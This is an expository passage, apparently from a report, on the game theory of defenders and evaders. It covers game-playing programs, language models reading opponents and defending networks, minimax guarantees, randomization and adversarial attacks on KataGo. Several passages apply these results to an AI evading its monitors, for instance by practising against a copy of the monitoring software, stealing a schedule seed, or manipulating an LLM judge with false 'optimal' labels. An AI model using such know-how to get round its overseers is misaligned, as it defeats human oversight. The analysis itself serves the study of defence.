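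Ataraxos does all this without a model of its human opponent. Even its guesses about hidden pieces come from games it played against itself. Niemeijer had three weeks to study Ataraxos, and the researchers had told him that it would not adapt to him. They paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos won with a good strategy computed in advance, and its training cost only a few thousand dollars.

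Obscuro provides some evidence about how much nested reasoning is worth. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after two moves a side, that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think". The methods behind the best poker programs need to trace such connections in full, which is infeasible in Fog of War chess because a single connected set can contain 10¹⁸ positions. Obscuro instead discards a position once it can tell that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out.

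Zhang and Sandholm accept that this shortcut can fail in theory, since a discarded position may still matter. But Obscuro can still bluff, and it won 16 of its 20 games against the top-ranked player. In this game, at least, a few levels of reasoning about what the opponent knows seem to be enough.

Extra calculation also brings diminishing returns. Zhang and Sandholm matched Obscuro against a copy of itself that had half as much time per move. It scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second per move, but only 52.3% with 16 seconds.

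The Generals.io program has to work out where an opponent is hiding. Straka and colleagues searched its network for signs of this and found one component that tended to focus on the area around the enemy base. They checked it in 2,048 games of the program against itself. After the two armies had met, but before the program had seen the base, the component focused on the correct three-by-three block of squares on 32% of turns, and within one block of it on 79%. Random guesses would achieve 1.6% and 12%.

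One possible explanation is that an enemy based nearby would already have attacked, so each turn without an attack makes the nearer locations less likely for its base. The researchers caution that they haven't shown this component affects the program's moves. If a program can draw such conclusions, the skill is as useful to a defender searching for an evader as to the evader.

### Language models that predict their opponents

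Each of these programs plays one game or a close variant of it. Language models are more general. Researchers have compared them with people by having both play simple games many times against programmed opponents, or bots.

Rock-paper-scissors is a useful test of outthinking an opponent because nobody can do better than chance against random play. A player who wins more than a third of the rounds over a long game must have found a pattern. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots, each of which followed a rule 90% of the time.

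Four bots had simple rules, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move, and people won between 58% and 66% of rounds against them. Two other bots changed their moves according to whether they had just won, lost or tied, and people won about 40% of rounds against those. The most complex bot's moves also depended on how it had changed its previous move, and people won 34% of rounds against it, no better than chance.

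To find out where people get stuck, Cross and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o, an older language model. The agent proposes explanations of a bot's behaviour in words and keeps those that correctly predict the bot's next moves. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same bots as people did. When the researchers gave it a correct description of the bot's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots.

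The agent improved when the researchers changed the kinds of rule it considered, but not when it generated more guesses of the same kind. If people are limited in the same way, their main difficulty is thinking of the right pattern, which they could exploit once they knew it. That is an analogy with software, though, and the experiment did not test it on people.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a larger dataset from the same research, with 411 people and 15 bots, and had language models play the same games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the patterns sooner. Their lead over people was largest against the two bots whose moves depended on the last outcome. No person or model did better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots. A smaller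 model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

The researchers also searched automatically for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The program that best described people, while staying simple, counts how often the opponent makes each move. The one for the Gemini models counts how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. These programs describe the players' behavior but may not match how the players chose their moves. Still, they suggest that a language model can spot a pattern in a patrol schedule that is too complicated for a human observer to notice.

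All the programs predict the opponent without accounting for the opponent's predictions of them. In that sense, Wang and colleagues classify both people and language models as level-1 players. This fits the finding that they all had more trouble with bots that tracked the player's habits.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found deeper reasoning in one model, GPT-5. One of the paper's two games, the inspection game, is close to a security game. The player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. The program tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how the employee reacts to the program's own choices.

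Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned 0.53 points a round and the 67 human players earned 0.55, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.37, because it shirked about 95% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to predict the inspector's choice before making its own, it earned 0.56, about the same as the human players. A defender who tested GPT-4.1 only with the ordinary instructions would have badly underestimated how well it could play.

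Sohail and colleagues tested rock-paper-scissors play against bots that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its scores rose as the bots became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. When the researchers fitted a model to its choices, GPT-5 most often seemed to reason exactly one level above its opponent, as the level-2 hider did in the hide-and-seek example. People did this reliably only against the simplest bot.

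The comparison warrants caution. People had three seconds to choose each move, while GPT-5 received a written history of the game every time. The researchers excluded the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model did not clearly indicate what a player believed. Players who more often judged the bot's level correctly did not score significantly higher.

The two studies reach different conclusions about how deeply language models reason about an opponent, and neither settles the question because they used different models and bots. They agree that by 2025 the best models could match or beat ordinary people at finding and using an opponent's patterns. Wang and colleagues note that their results describe average players and that human experts might do better.

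### Language models as defenders

A defender can use language models too. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to protect computer networks against an intruder, and compared the models' plans with those of an exact Stackelberg optimiser.

They described each network as an attack graph, a map of the steps from the outside to the intruder's target. The chance of success along a route is the product of the chances at each step, and the intruder takes the route with the highest chance. The defender has a budget for security controls, such as two-factor login, each of which lowers the intruder's chances at certain steps.

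A good defensive plan accounts for every route an intruder could take. Suppose there are two separate routes and the intruder is sure to succeed on either. A control that halves the chance of success on one route achieves nothing by itself, because the intruder will take the other. Adding a second control that does the same on the other route reduces the intruder's chance to one in two.

The researchers used seven graphs with between 6 and 30 points, and set several budgets for each. The language models' plans were close to the optimum on the first four graphs but clearly worse on the other three, which were generally larger. The models were given ratings of high, medium and low, while the optimiser had numbers, so poor reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The numbers were also assumptions, and nobody knows how well the "optimal" plans would work on a real network.

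The optimiser solved each problem in a few seconds, while the language models usually took several minutes. Malacaria and Zhang also cite earlier results in which the same method typically solved graphs with 20,000 points in less than four minutes. Human defenders who can write down their network and put reasonable numbers on it can therefore run the optimiser instead of trying to match a clever evader's calculations themselves, although an evader with the same information could run it too.

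The models were less reliable at judging plans. A panel of language models rated each plan without knowing its source. On the smallest graph, their ratings agreed closely with the calculated risk, with a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would be perfect agreement. On the largest graph, the correlation was only −0.27. Of the four models, Claude produced the plans closest to the optimum, but its plans received the lowest average rating.

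When the researchers labelled a poor plan "optimal", its ratings rose sharply. An evader who could influence how plans are described might exploit this weakness against a defender who relies on a language model to check plans.

### From games to the world

The matches show that hidden information and bluffing no longer protect good human players from a well-trained program. They are weaker evidence about evasion outside games, where the players don't have a complete set of rules.

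Ataraxos trained on a simulator that can play millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. No such simulator exists for a police force or a company's security staff. But an evader that obtained a copy of the software monitoring it could practise against that software as often as it liked.

The matches do not test all five advantages either. Ataraxos had a fixed strategy, so it could not mislead an opponent in one game and exploit that in the next. Twenty games is also little time to find a program's weaknesses, and people have found serious ones in superhuman Go programs. A program playing a board game cannot invent a new kind of move, so evidence about that ability has to come from cyber exercises and real incidents.

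The meaning of a win rate also depends on what happens after a failure. Obscuro won 80% of its games against the top-ranked player. Suppose an evader had the same chance of getting past each of five independent checks. If a single failure meant capture, it would get past all five only 33% of the time. If it could try all five without penalty and needed to get past only one, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

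## What equilibrium play guarantees and what a fallible defender loses

In a zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, a defender can limit the evader's average gain to a fixed amount, however well the evader reasons. The evader can secure that same average whatever the defender does. John von Neumann proved both results in 1928 as the minimax theorem.

To see why, change the game with one guard and two targets so that both sides put the same value on each target. A successful attack on A now costs the defender 3 and gains the evader 3, and a successful attack on B costs and gains 1. (In the earlier version, the defender lost 1 at either target.)

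### Why the evader's intelligence makes no difference

As before, an attack on A is worth 3(1 − *c*) to the evader and an attack on B is worth *c*, where *c* is the coverage of A. An evader who sometimes attacks A and sometimes B gets an average of these values, which can't exceed the larger one. The defender therefore makes the larger value as small as possible, again by setting *c* to 3/4, which makes both attacks worth 0.75.

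At that coverage, better reasoning gains the evader nothing, because it can affect only the choice between two equally good attacks.

The evader has a matching plan, which is to attack A one time in four and B the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is then 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 when the guard is at A and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 when the guard is at B, so no defender can hold it to less. The value of the game is therefore 0.75 to the evader and −0.75 to the defender.

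Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) point out in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* that in zero-sum games, the best open commitment gives the same result as equilibrium play when both sides move at once. The defender therefore loses nothing if the evader learns the probabilities.

The defender needs to know only its own losses to find this plan. An evader with other aims may choose different targets, but whatever it chooses, the defender loses at most 0.75 on average. This matters if the evader is an AI system whose aims its developers don't know.

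### What the defender has to get right

The guarantee depends on four conditions. The defender must model the game correctly, with every target listed and correctly valued. The defender must also compute the right probabilities for that game, which nobody can do for some very large games. The random draw must stay private, and the guards must follow it.

Lapses in execution are the easiest to quantify. Suppose the guard misses one shift in ten at either post and the defender doesn't notice. A is then covered 67.5% of the time instead of 75%, and an attack on A is worth 0.975. A defender who knows about the absences can send the guard to A on about 81% of days, which limits the evader to 0.825, so two-thirds of the extra loss comes from not knowing about the absences.

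The ceiling also applies only to the average. On any one day the evader may get into A and cost the defender 3.

### The cost of the wrong probabilities

Exploitability measures how far a plan falls short of the guarantee. For zero-sum games, Milec and colleagues define it as a perfect opponent's expected payoff against the plan, minus the value of the game. The table applies this definition to the two targets worth 3 and 1.

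| Coverage of A | Worth of attacking A | Worth of attacking B | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

A defender who tosses a fair coin doubles the evader's gain, from 0.75 to 1.5. To get this, the evader only has to know that A is worth more. Randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than being completely predictable, since a guard who never leaves A gives the evader only 1.

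Each percentage point of coverage missing from A adds 0.03 to the evader's gain, while each excess point adds 0.01, so a defender who can't set the probabilities exactly should err towards covering A too much. The loss grows gradually with the size of the mistake, whereas in the original game it jumps.

The defender can still do better by departing from 3/4 if the evader is weak. Against an evader who picks a target at random, the defender does best by guarding A every day, which reduces its average loss to 0.5. An evader who notices will attack B every time and raise the loss to 1. Compared with staying at 3/4, the defender loses 0.25 less if it is right about the evader and 0.25 more if it is wrong.

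### One guard and ten targets

The guarantee can also be poor. With one guard and ten equally valuable targets, the best plan covers each target 10% of the time, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time. More careful thought can't improve this plan, because ten coverage probabilities that add up to 100% can't all be above 10%. The evader's intelligence doesn't matter either, since an evader who picks a target at random also succeeds 90% of the time.

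Resources matter more here than intelligence on either side. Each extra guard lowers the evader's chance of success by ten percentage points, so the defender needs five guards to reduce it to 50%. With only one guard, bricking up five of the ten entrances would reduce it to 80%, as would hiring a second guard.

### Models of defenders who make mistakes

Few security game models treat the defender as the player who makes mistakes. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) does so by applying the quantal formula to the defender's choice of plan.

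In their model, the defender divides a budget between two sites. Spending *r* on a site cuts an attack's chance of success there to exp(−*r*), so one unit lowers it from 100% to 37%, and five units lower it to 0.7%. The attacker sees the actual division, not just its probabilities, and attacks the site where the expected loss is greater. With a budget of 10 and two equally valuable sites, the best plan is to spend 5 on each. Randomness in the defender's choice hides nothing from this attacker, so it is pure error.

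The defender chooses from a list of plans and is more likely to choose the better ones. Azim and Abdallah measure the harm from the defender's errors by the "price of quantal anarchy", the defender's average loss divided by the loss under the best plan. They prove that the probability of choosing the best plan never falls as λ rises. In their simulations, λ ran from 10 to 10,000, and the second site was worth 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times as much as the first. The ratio of losses was highest when the second site was worth half as much as the first, and they conclude that errors help the attacker most when the sites differ in value.

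The ratio also has a proven upper limit, but it is very loose. For five plans, a budget of 10 and equal sites, the limit is about 110,000. The loss there can't exceed 1 and the best plan's loss is 0.0067, so the true ratio can't exceed 148.

The figures below are calculated from one of their lists, which shows where the damage comes from. The list contains the even split, two near-even splits, and two absurd plans that put all the money on one site.

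| λ | Chance of choosing the best plan | Chance of an absurd plan | Average loss compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 30 times |
| 10 | 34% | 0.003% | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 78% | practically none | 1.06 times |

At a λ of 10, the defender chooses almost at random among the three sensible plans but loses very little by doing so. At a λ of 1, nearly all the loss comes from choosing the absurd plans. As with evaders, the quantal formula leaves out errors of belief, such as misjudging how good a plan is, and a clever evader would look for such mistakes. Azim and Abdallah tested no people, so their values of λ are weak evidence about real security staff.

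Abdallah and other researchers had earlier studied defenders who misweigh probabilities, as people do in prospect theory. A common formula from the economist Drazen Prelec replaces a probability *p* with exp(−(−ln *p*)^α), where α is below 1 for a person who misweighs. When α is 0.65, the defender treats a 1% chance as about 7% and a 90% chance as 79%.

Suppose the second site in the two-site game is worth three times as much as the first. The best plan spends about 4.45 on the first site and 5.55 on the second, which makes the expected loss 0.012 at either site. Under this formula, a defender with an α of 0.65 sees the second site as twice as dangerous as the first, because its small remaining risk feels larger than it is. The defender therefore moves money from the first site to the second until they feel equally safe, at about 3.5 and 6.5. The attacker then goes to the first site, where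 the expected loss is 0.029, two and a half times the loss under the best plan.

If the two sites are equally valuable, the same distortion does no harm because it affects both alike. In this model, an attacker gains from the defender's psychology only when the sites differ in value, and has to look for the one the defender cares less about.

### When it pays to be the limited player

Outside zero-sum games, the less capable player can have the advantage. Gilboa and Samet showed this in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989) for repeated games between a player with unbounded rationality and a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine's state determines its move, then changes depending on the other player's move. In their model, the machine can get from any state to any other, so it never punishes an opponent forever for an early move.

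The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever machine it faces. It essentially experiments until it understands the machine, then does whatever works best against it. The limited player can rely on this, and in some games can use it for what Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail".

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a suitable game for an example. In the version used by Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Consider a machine with three states:

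- In state 1, the machine defects. It moves to state 2 once the other player cooperates.
- In state 2, it cooperates. It returns to state 1 if the other player cooperates too, and goes to state 3 if not.
- In state 3, it defects until the other player cooperates, and then returns to state 1.

An opponent who always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in turn, for an average of 1.5. Always defecting earns 1, and defecting only when the machine cooperates earns 0, 4 and 0, for an average of 1.33. Even for a cleverer opponent, the best reply is to cooperate every time, and the machine then averages 3.5.

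A defender who follows a rigid rule could benefit in the same way if the evader wants something that the defender can grant or withhold, such as access to a network. When the evader's gain is exactly the defender's loss, the defender has nothing to bargain with. Gilboa and Samet also prove that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its maximin level, the most the automaton can guarantee itself. In the game with targets worth 3 and 1, the smallest loss that a machine making no random choices can guarantee is 1, which it gets by guarding A every day.

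Fortnow and Whang explain the difference by comparing the Prisoner's Dilemma with Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can get at most 4 from a round if the other cooperates and at most 1 if the other defects, so each can reward or punish the other. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants a match can get 1 whichever side the other shows.

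A limited defender may still be able to protect itself in a zero-sum game, because the evader also has limits. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008), Neyman and Spencer studied games between two automata of different sizes, each chosen at random from a set of machines. An earlier result by Elchanan Ben-Porath implies that the larger machine has a lasting advantage only if it is exponentially larger. Neyman and Spencer show that in Matching Pennies, predicting a machine with *k* states almost perfectly takes roughly 2^*k* states, or about a million for a machine with 20 states.

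This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a computer needs only 20 bits of memory to have a million states. The number of rounds may be a greater obstacle for the opponent. Neyman and Spencer report that an opponent with unlimited memory can outguess the machine completely once the number of rounds is large compared with *k* log *k*. For a machine with 1,000 states, that product is about 10,000 (using logarithms to base 2), which is 27 years of daily patrols but less than three hours for a system that decides every second. These figures are only a rough guide, because the results describe the limit of large machines. The results also assume that the defender chooses its machine well, and a person's habits may be far easier to predict.

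### What better surveillance is worth

*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) shows that superior surveillance gives an evader only a limited benefit in zero-sum security games. The evader in their model watches the defender's postings on *k* occasions, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and attacks accordingly. The "lazy" defender plans as if the evader knew the probabilities exactly.

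The lazy defender never does worse than the value of the game, because a badly informed evader can do no better than choose the best target. A defender who knew *k*, the number of observations the evader has made, could do better by exploiting the evader's ignorance. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the advantage is at most of the order of √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*), where *m* is the number of guards or other resources and *d* is the most targets that one of them can cover at once. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of targets. The proof gives the same bound on what the defender loses when an evader with *k* observations becomes perfectly informed.

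The limit falls slowly, however. For ten guards who each cover one target, the difference is at most 0.53 after 100 observations, 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.07 after 10,000. An evader who has watched a daily schedule for three months could therefore still gain from better surveillance, though the real difference may be much smaller than these limits.

Blum and colleagues also construct a game in which surveillance matters a great deal. Suppose the defender can cover 126 targets at a time out of 12,600, and gets 1 for stopping an attack and 0 otherwise. Spreading the coverage evenly gives an expected payoff of 0.01. The defender could instead rotate at random among ten patterns on just 252 of the targets, arranged so that each of the 252 appears in five patterns. An evader who has watched five times has seen at most five patterns, and at least one of the 252 targets was in none of them. If the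 evader attacks there, the defender stops it half the time. But an evader who knows the whole plan attacks one of the other 12,348 targets and always succeeds. (The trap also depends on the evader choosing among the 252 when other targets look equally unguarded, as the paper's tie-breaking rule ensures.)

The lazy defender is near-optimal in zero-sum games but can be far from optimal in others. In another of the paper's examples, the evader values two targets equally, while the defender wants it to attack target 1. Covering each target exactly half the time is the best plan against a perfectly informed evader who breaks the tie in favour of target 1, and it gives the defender a payoff of 1/2. An evader who relies on a sample sees slightly uneven frequencies and attacks each target equally often, so the defender's payoff falls to 0. Covering target 1 slightly less than target 2 restores nearly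 all of the 1/2 once the evader has enough observations to notice the difference, so better surveillance by the evader helps the defender in this game. (The paper has the defender cover target 1 slightly more, but that would send the evader to target 2.)

All these results concern surveillance that reveals the defender's probabilities. They do not cover an evader who can see today's posting, because they require the draw to stay private.

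### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A defender in a large game may have no equilibrium to follow, only a strategy that has beaten every opponent so far. Such a strategy can still be highly exploitable, as the history of Go programs shows. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit.

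Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether KataGo had reached equilibrium play. They froze a copy of it and trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat that copy. The adversaries could not see KataGo's weights, but while planning they could query its network for its reply in any position.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and trained a second adversary, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It still won 95.7%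 of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs at Go. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat KataGo and several other leading programs without a computer's help.

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a perfect opponent would do at least as well. If the players take each colour equally often, each can secure half the wins with perfect play. KataGo lost 95.7% of its games to the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 45 percentage points, even though it beats every human who plays normally. KataGo had the right rules and made the moves it chose, and Go players have no information to hide. It failed to meet the remaining condition, that the defender must have computed the right strategy.

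Programmers have since tried to remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defended program took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's kind was to blame.

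| Defence | New attack | Positions the defended program searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Makes the program give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
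| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Crowded ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained versions of KataGo did defend well against the original ring attack. When the program from the nine rounds searched enough positions, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries it had met. The long-ring attack almost stopped working against this program once it searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding one. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences.

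But an attacker who could adapt always found another way to win, often with much less computing than it took to train the defended program. The long-ring attack used less than 5% as much. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as the one used for an earlier Stratego program. They also suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker searches for a weakness. All their adversaries trained against opponents that did not update, with no limit on the number of games.

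In these experiments, the more skilful side had the hidden weakness. A human defender might find such a weakness in a cleverer evader if the defender can practise against a copy of the evader. An evader with a copy of the defender's monitoring software might likewise find a weakness in the software, so a monitor that has caught every attempt so far may be as vulnerable as KataGo was.

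## Randomness: how a predictable defender is exploited

The minimax guarantee holds only while the evader cannot tell where the guard will be on a given day. A defender can calculate the right probabilities and still lose the guarantee if the daily choices follow a pattern or the evader sees part of the day's plan before attacking. An evader with a copy of the defender's scheduling program may be able to predict the guard's position without observing anything.

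### Too few coin tosses

Matching Pennies is the simplest game for measuring how much a player loses by following a pattern. In one version, a building has a north door and a south door, and each day a guard and an evader each pick one. The guard wins a point from the evader if they pick the same door and loses a point to the evader if they don't. The value of this game is 0, which the guard can guarantee on average by tossing a fair coin every day to choose a door.

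Over *n* days, that takes *n* tosses, or *n* random bits. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2018) shows what happens to a player who has fewer.

Suppose the guard uses two coin tosses to pick one of four schedules for four days: NNSS, NSSN, SNNS or SSNN. The evader knows the list but not the tosses. On day 1, half the schedules start at each door, so the evader can only guess. After seeing where the guard was that day, it can narrow the list to two schedules, but these differ on day 2, so it has to guess again. After day 2 only one schedule fits, and the evader is certain to win on days 3 and 4. On average it wins on three of the four days.

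Budinich and Fortnow's lemma generalizes the example. If the guard has only *n*(1 − *g*) random bits for *n* days, the evader can win at least *g* points a day on average. In the example, *g* is 1/2.

The evader first lists every schedule that the guard's tosses could produce, of which there are 2 to the power *n*(1 − *g*). Each day it finds the door where most of the remaining schedules place the guard, and goes to the other one. It then crosses out the schedules that do not match what the guard did.

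The reason this works can be seen from a running total of the evader's points minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of schedules left, which is the number of bits the evader still doesn't know. If a share *p* of the remaining schedules agrees with the majority on a given day, the evader wins with probability *p*. It therefore expects to gain 2*p* − 1 points and learn −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. The expected rise in the running total is the sum of the two.

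| Share in the majority, *p* | Points expected | Bits learned | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rise is never less than 1. As *p* goes from 1/2 to 1, the number of bits learned falls from 1 to 0 along a curve that never goes below the line 2 − 2*p*, and adding 2*p* − 1 to that line gives exactly 1. So on any day when the evader cannot expect to win, it learns something that helps it later.

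The total starts at −*n*(1 − *g*) and rises by at least 1 a day on average, so after *n* days it is at least *ng*. At least one schedule is always left, so the logarithm is never negative, and the evader therefore scores at least *ng* points.

With 100 days and 80 random bits, *g* is 0.2, so the evader gains at least 0.2 points a day, which means winning 60 days and losing 40. The guard can limit the evader to this gain by tossing a coin for 80 days and following a fixed pattern for the last 20. The evader then wins half of the first 80 days and all of the last 20.

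### Other games, and habits

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended this to all two-player zero-sum games. They measure randomness by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. If the entropy of the defender's plan falls short of what equilibrium play needs by any fixed percentage, the evader can beat the value of the game by a fixed amount per round.

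In the game with targets worth 3 and 1, the equilibrium plan sends the guard to A with probability 3/4. Each day's draw has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the defender needs about 81 bits of randomness for 100 days. Hubáček and colleagues point to a sharper bound by Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada, which can be used to calculate how much more the defender loses when it has too little randomness. With 80% of the randomness it needs, the defender loses at least 0.80 a day on average instead of 0.75. It can keep the loss to 0.80 by following the equilibrium plan on 80 days and leaving the guard at A on the other 20.

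The shortage of randomness does little harm here because a guard who never leaves A loses only 1. In Matching Pennies, a guard with no randomness loses every day.

Entropy also applies to people, who have habits rather than a fixed supply of coin tosses. Suppose a guard changes doors on 60% of days. Each day's choice has 0.97 bits of entropy, so the lemma guarantees the evader only 0.03 points a day. But an evader who always bets on a change wins 60% of the time and gains an average of 0.2 points a day, as much as from a guard who is 20 tosses short in 100. A slight daily bias can therefore lose the guard far more points than the entropy shortfall alone would indicate.

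Outside zero-sum games, players sometimes need almost no randomness. Hubáček and colleagues describe a version of Matching Pennies in which the players can also cooperate, for 3 points each, or punish each other. In one equilibrium they cooperate in every round but the last, when each tosses a single coin. The threat of punishment keeps them cooperating, so neither needs to be unpredictable before the last round.

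### A short secret seed

The evader in the lemma needs an enormous amount of computation. With 80 random bits there are about 10²⁴ possible schedules, and each day the evader has to work out which action most of the remaining ones prescribe. Budinich and Fortnow show that if both players have realistic limits on computation, a defender may need very few random bits.

"Realistic" here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game. The result also depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, since a computer can do it quickly but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

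If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from random. The guard can keep the seed secret and use the sequence to choose doors. If an efficient evader won noticeably more than half the time against this guard, it would have to do better than chance on at least one day. Anyone could then test a sequence by having the evader play against it and checking whether the evader wins on that day. The evader would win exactly half the time against truly random choices and more often against the generator's, so this would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two, which is impossible.

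The seed can be as short as any fixed power of *n*, such as its square root or tenth root, once *n* is large enough. Budinich and Fortnow also prove the converse, that players limited to polynomial time need more random bits than this if one-way functions don't exist.

Hubáček and colleagues extended the converse to zero-sum games in which neither side has an action that is always at least as good as its others. Without one-way functions, an efficient evader can work out enough of the defender's hidden random bits to predict a move. The gain they can prove is small because it comes from a single round, so the average gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. They leave open how much an efficient evader could win.

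An evader therefore has to break the cryptography or steal the seed to outguess a defender who uses a good generator. A 256-bit seed is too long to guess, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and an evader that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Being better at reading people or planning ahead doesn't shorten that search.

This protection isn't guaranteed, though, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and an evader better at mathematics than people might find a flaw in a trusted generator. The theorems also concern what happens as games get very long, so they don't establish how long a seed must be in practice.

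A defender who makes few decisions can randomize without cryptography. Tossing a coin twice each morning, and sending the guard to B only after two heads, gives the 3/4 and 1/4 probabilities that the game requires. Pseudorandom generators matter more for software that makes thousands of draws a second.

A stolen seed also does more damage than a leaked coin toss, which reveals only that day's posting. Anyone who copies the seed and knows the generator can work out every later posting until the defender changes the seed. A defender who uses a generator should change the seed often and keep it off any machine the evader might reach.

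Budinich and Fortnow describe an even shorter seed, with a length proportional to the logarithm of *n*, but it works only for a player who can use more computing time than the opponent. There are so few seeds of that length that an opponent with enough time could try them all. Such a seed therefore doesn't help a defender against an evader with more computing power.

### How well people and language models randomise

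Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on a lopsided version of Matching Pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier given to people. The table below shows the payoffs in terms of the two doors, with a basic prize of $10. Each cell gives the guard's prize, then the evader's.

| | Evader goes north | Evader goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard goes north | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
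| Guard goes south | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

The evader's own prizes are the same at both doors, so if the guard favours one door, the evader will use the other. In equilibrium the guard therefore goes north half the time, no matter how much the $80 prize there is raised. But 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects went north for the $80 prize. An evader who expects this goes south and earns $19.60 on average, instead of the $15 it would earn against a guard who tossed a coin.

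Foster notes that in other laboratory games, people's choices in aggregate often come close to equilibrium, while individuals depart from it. This helps a defender little, because an evader watches particular guards. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play their games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium.

Six language models did no better than Goeree and Holt's subjects. When they reasoned before answering, they chose the equivalent of the north door in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Foster read a sample of the replies and found that several models had worked out the equilibrium correctly, then argued for one door anyway. In one reply, Gemma 4's stated reason was "But since I have to pick one". Foster cites a similar finding by Alonso Silva, in which language models could work out the right strategy for two simple games but did not follow it when they played.

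In a second task, with no opponent or prizes, Foster told each model to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise, so the model only had to carry out the plan. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time, even when its probability was only two in three. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when it should have done so in about 166. A guard who chose this way would be at A every day, even if told to be there only three days in four.

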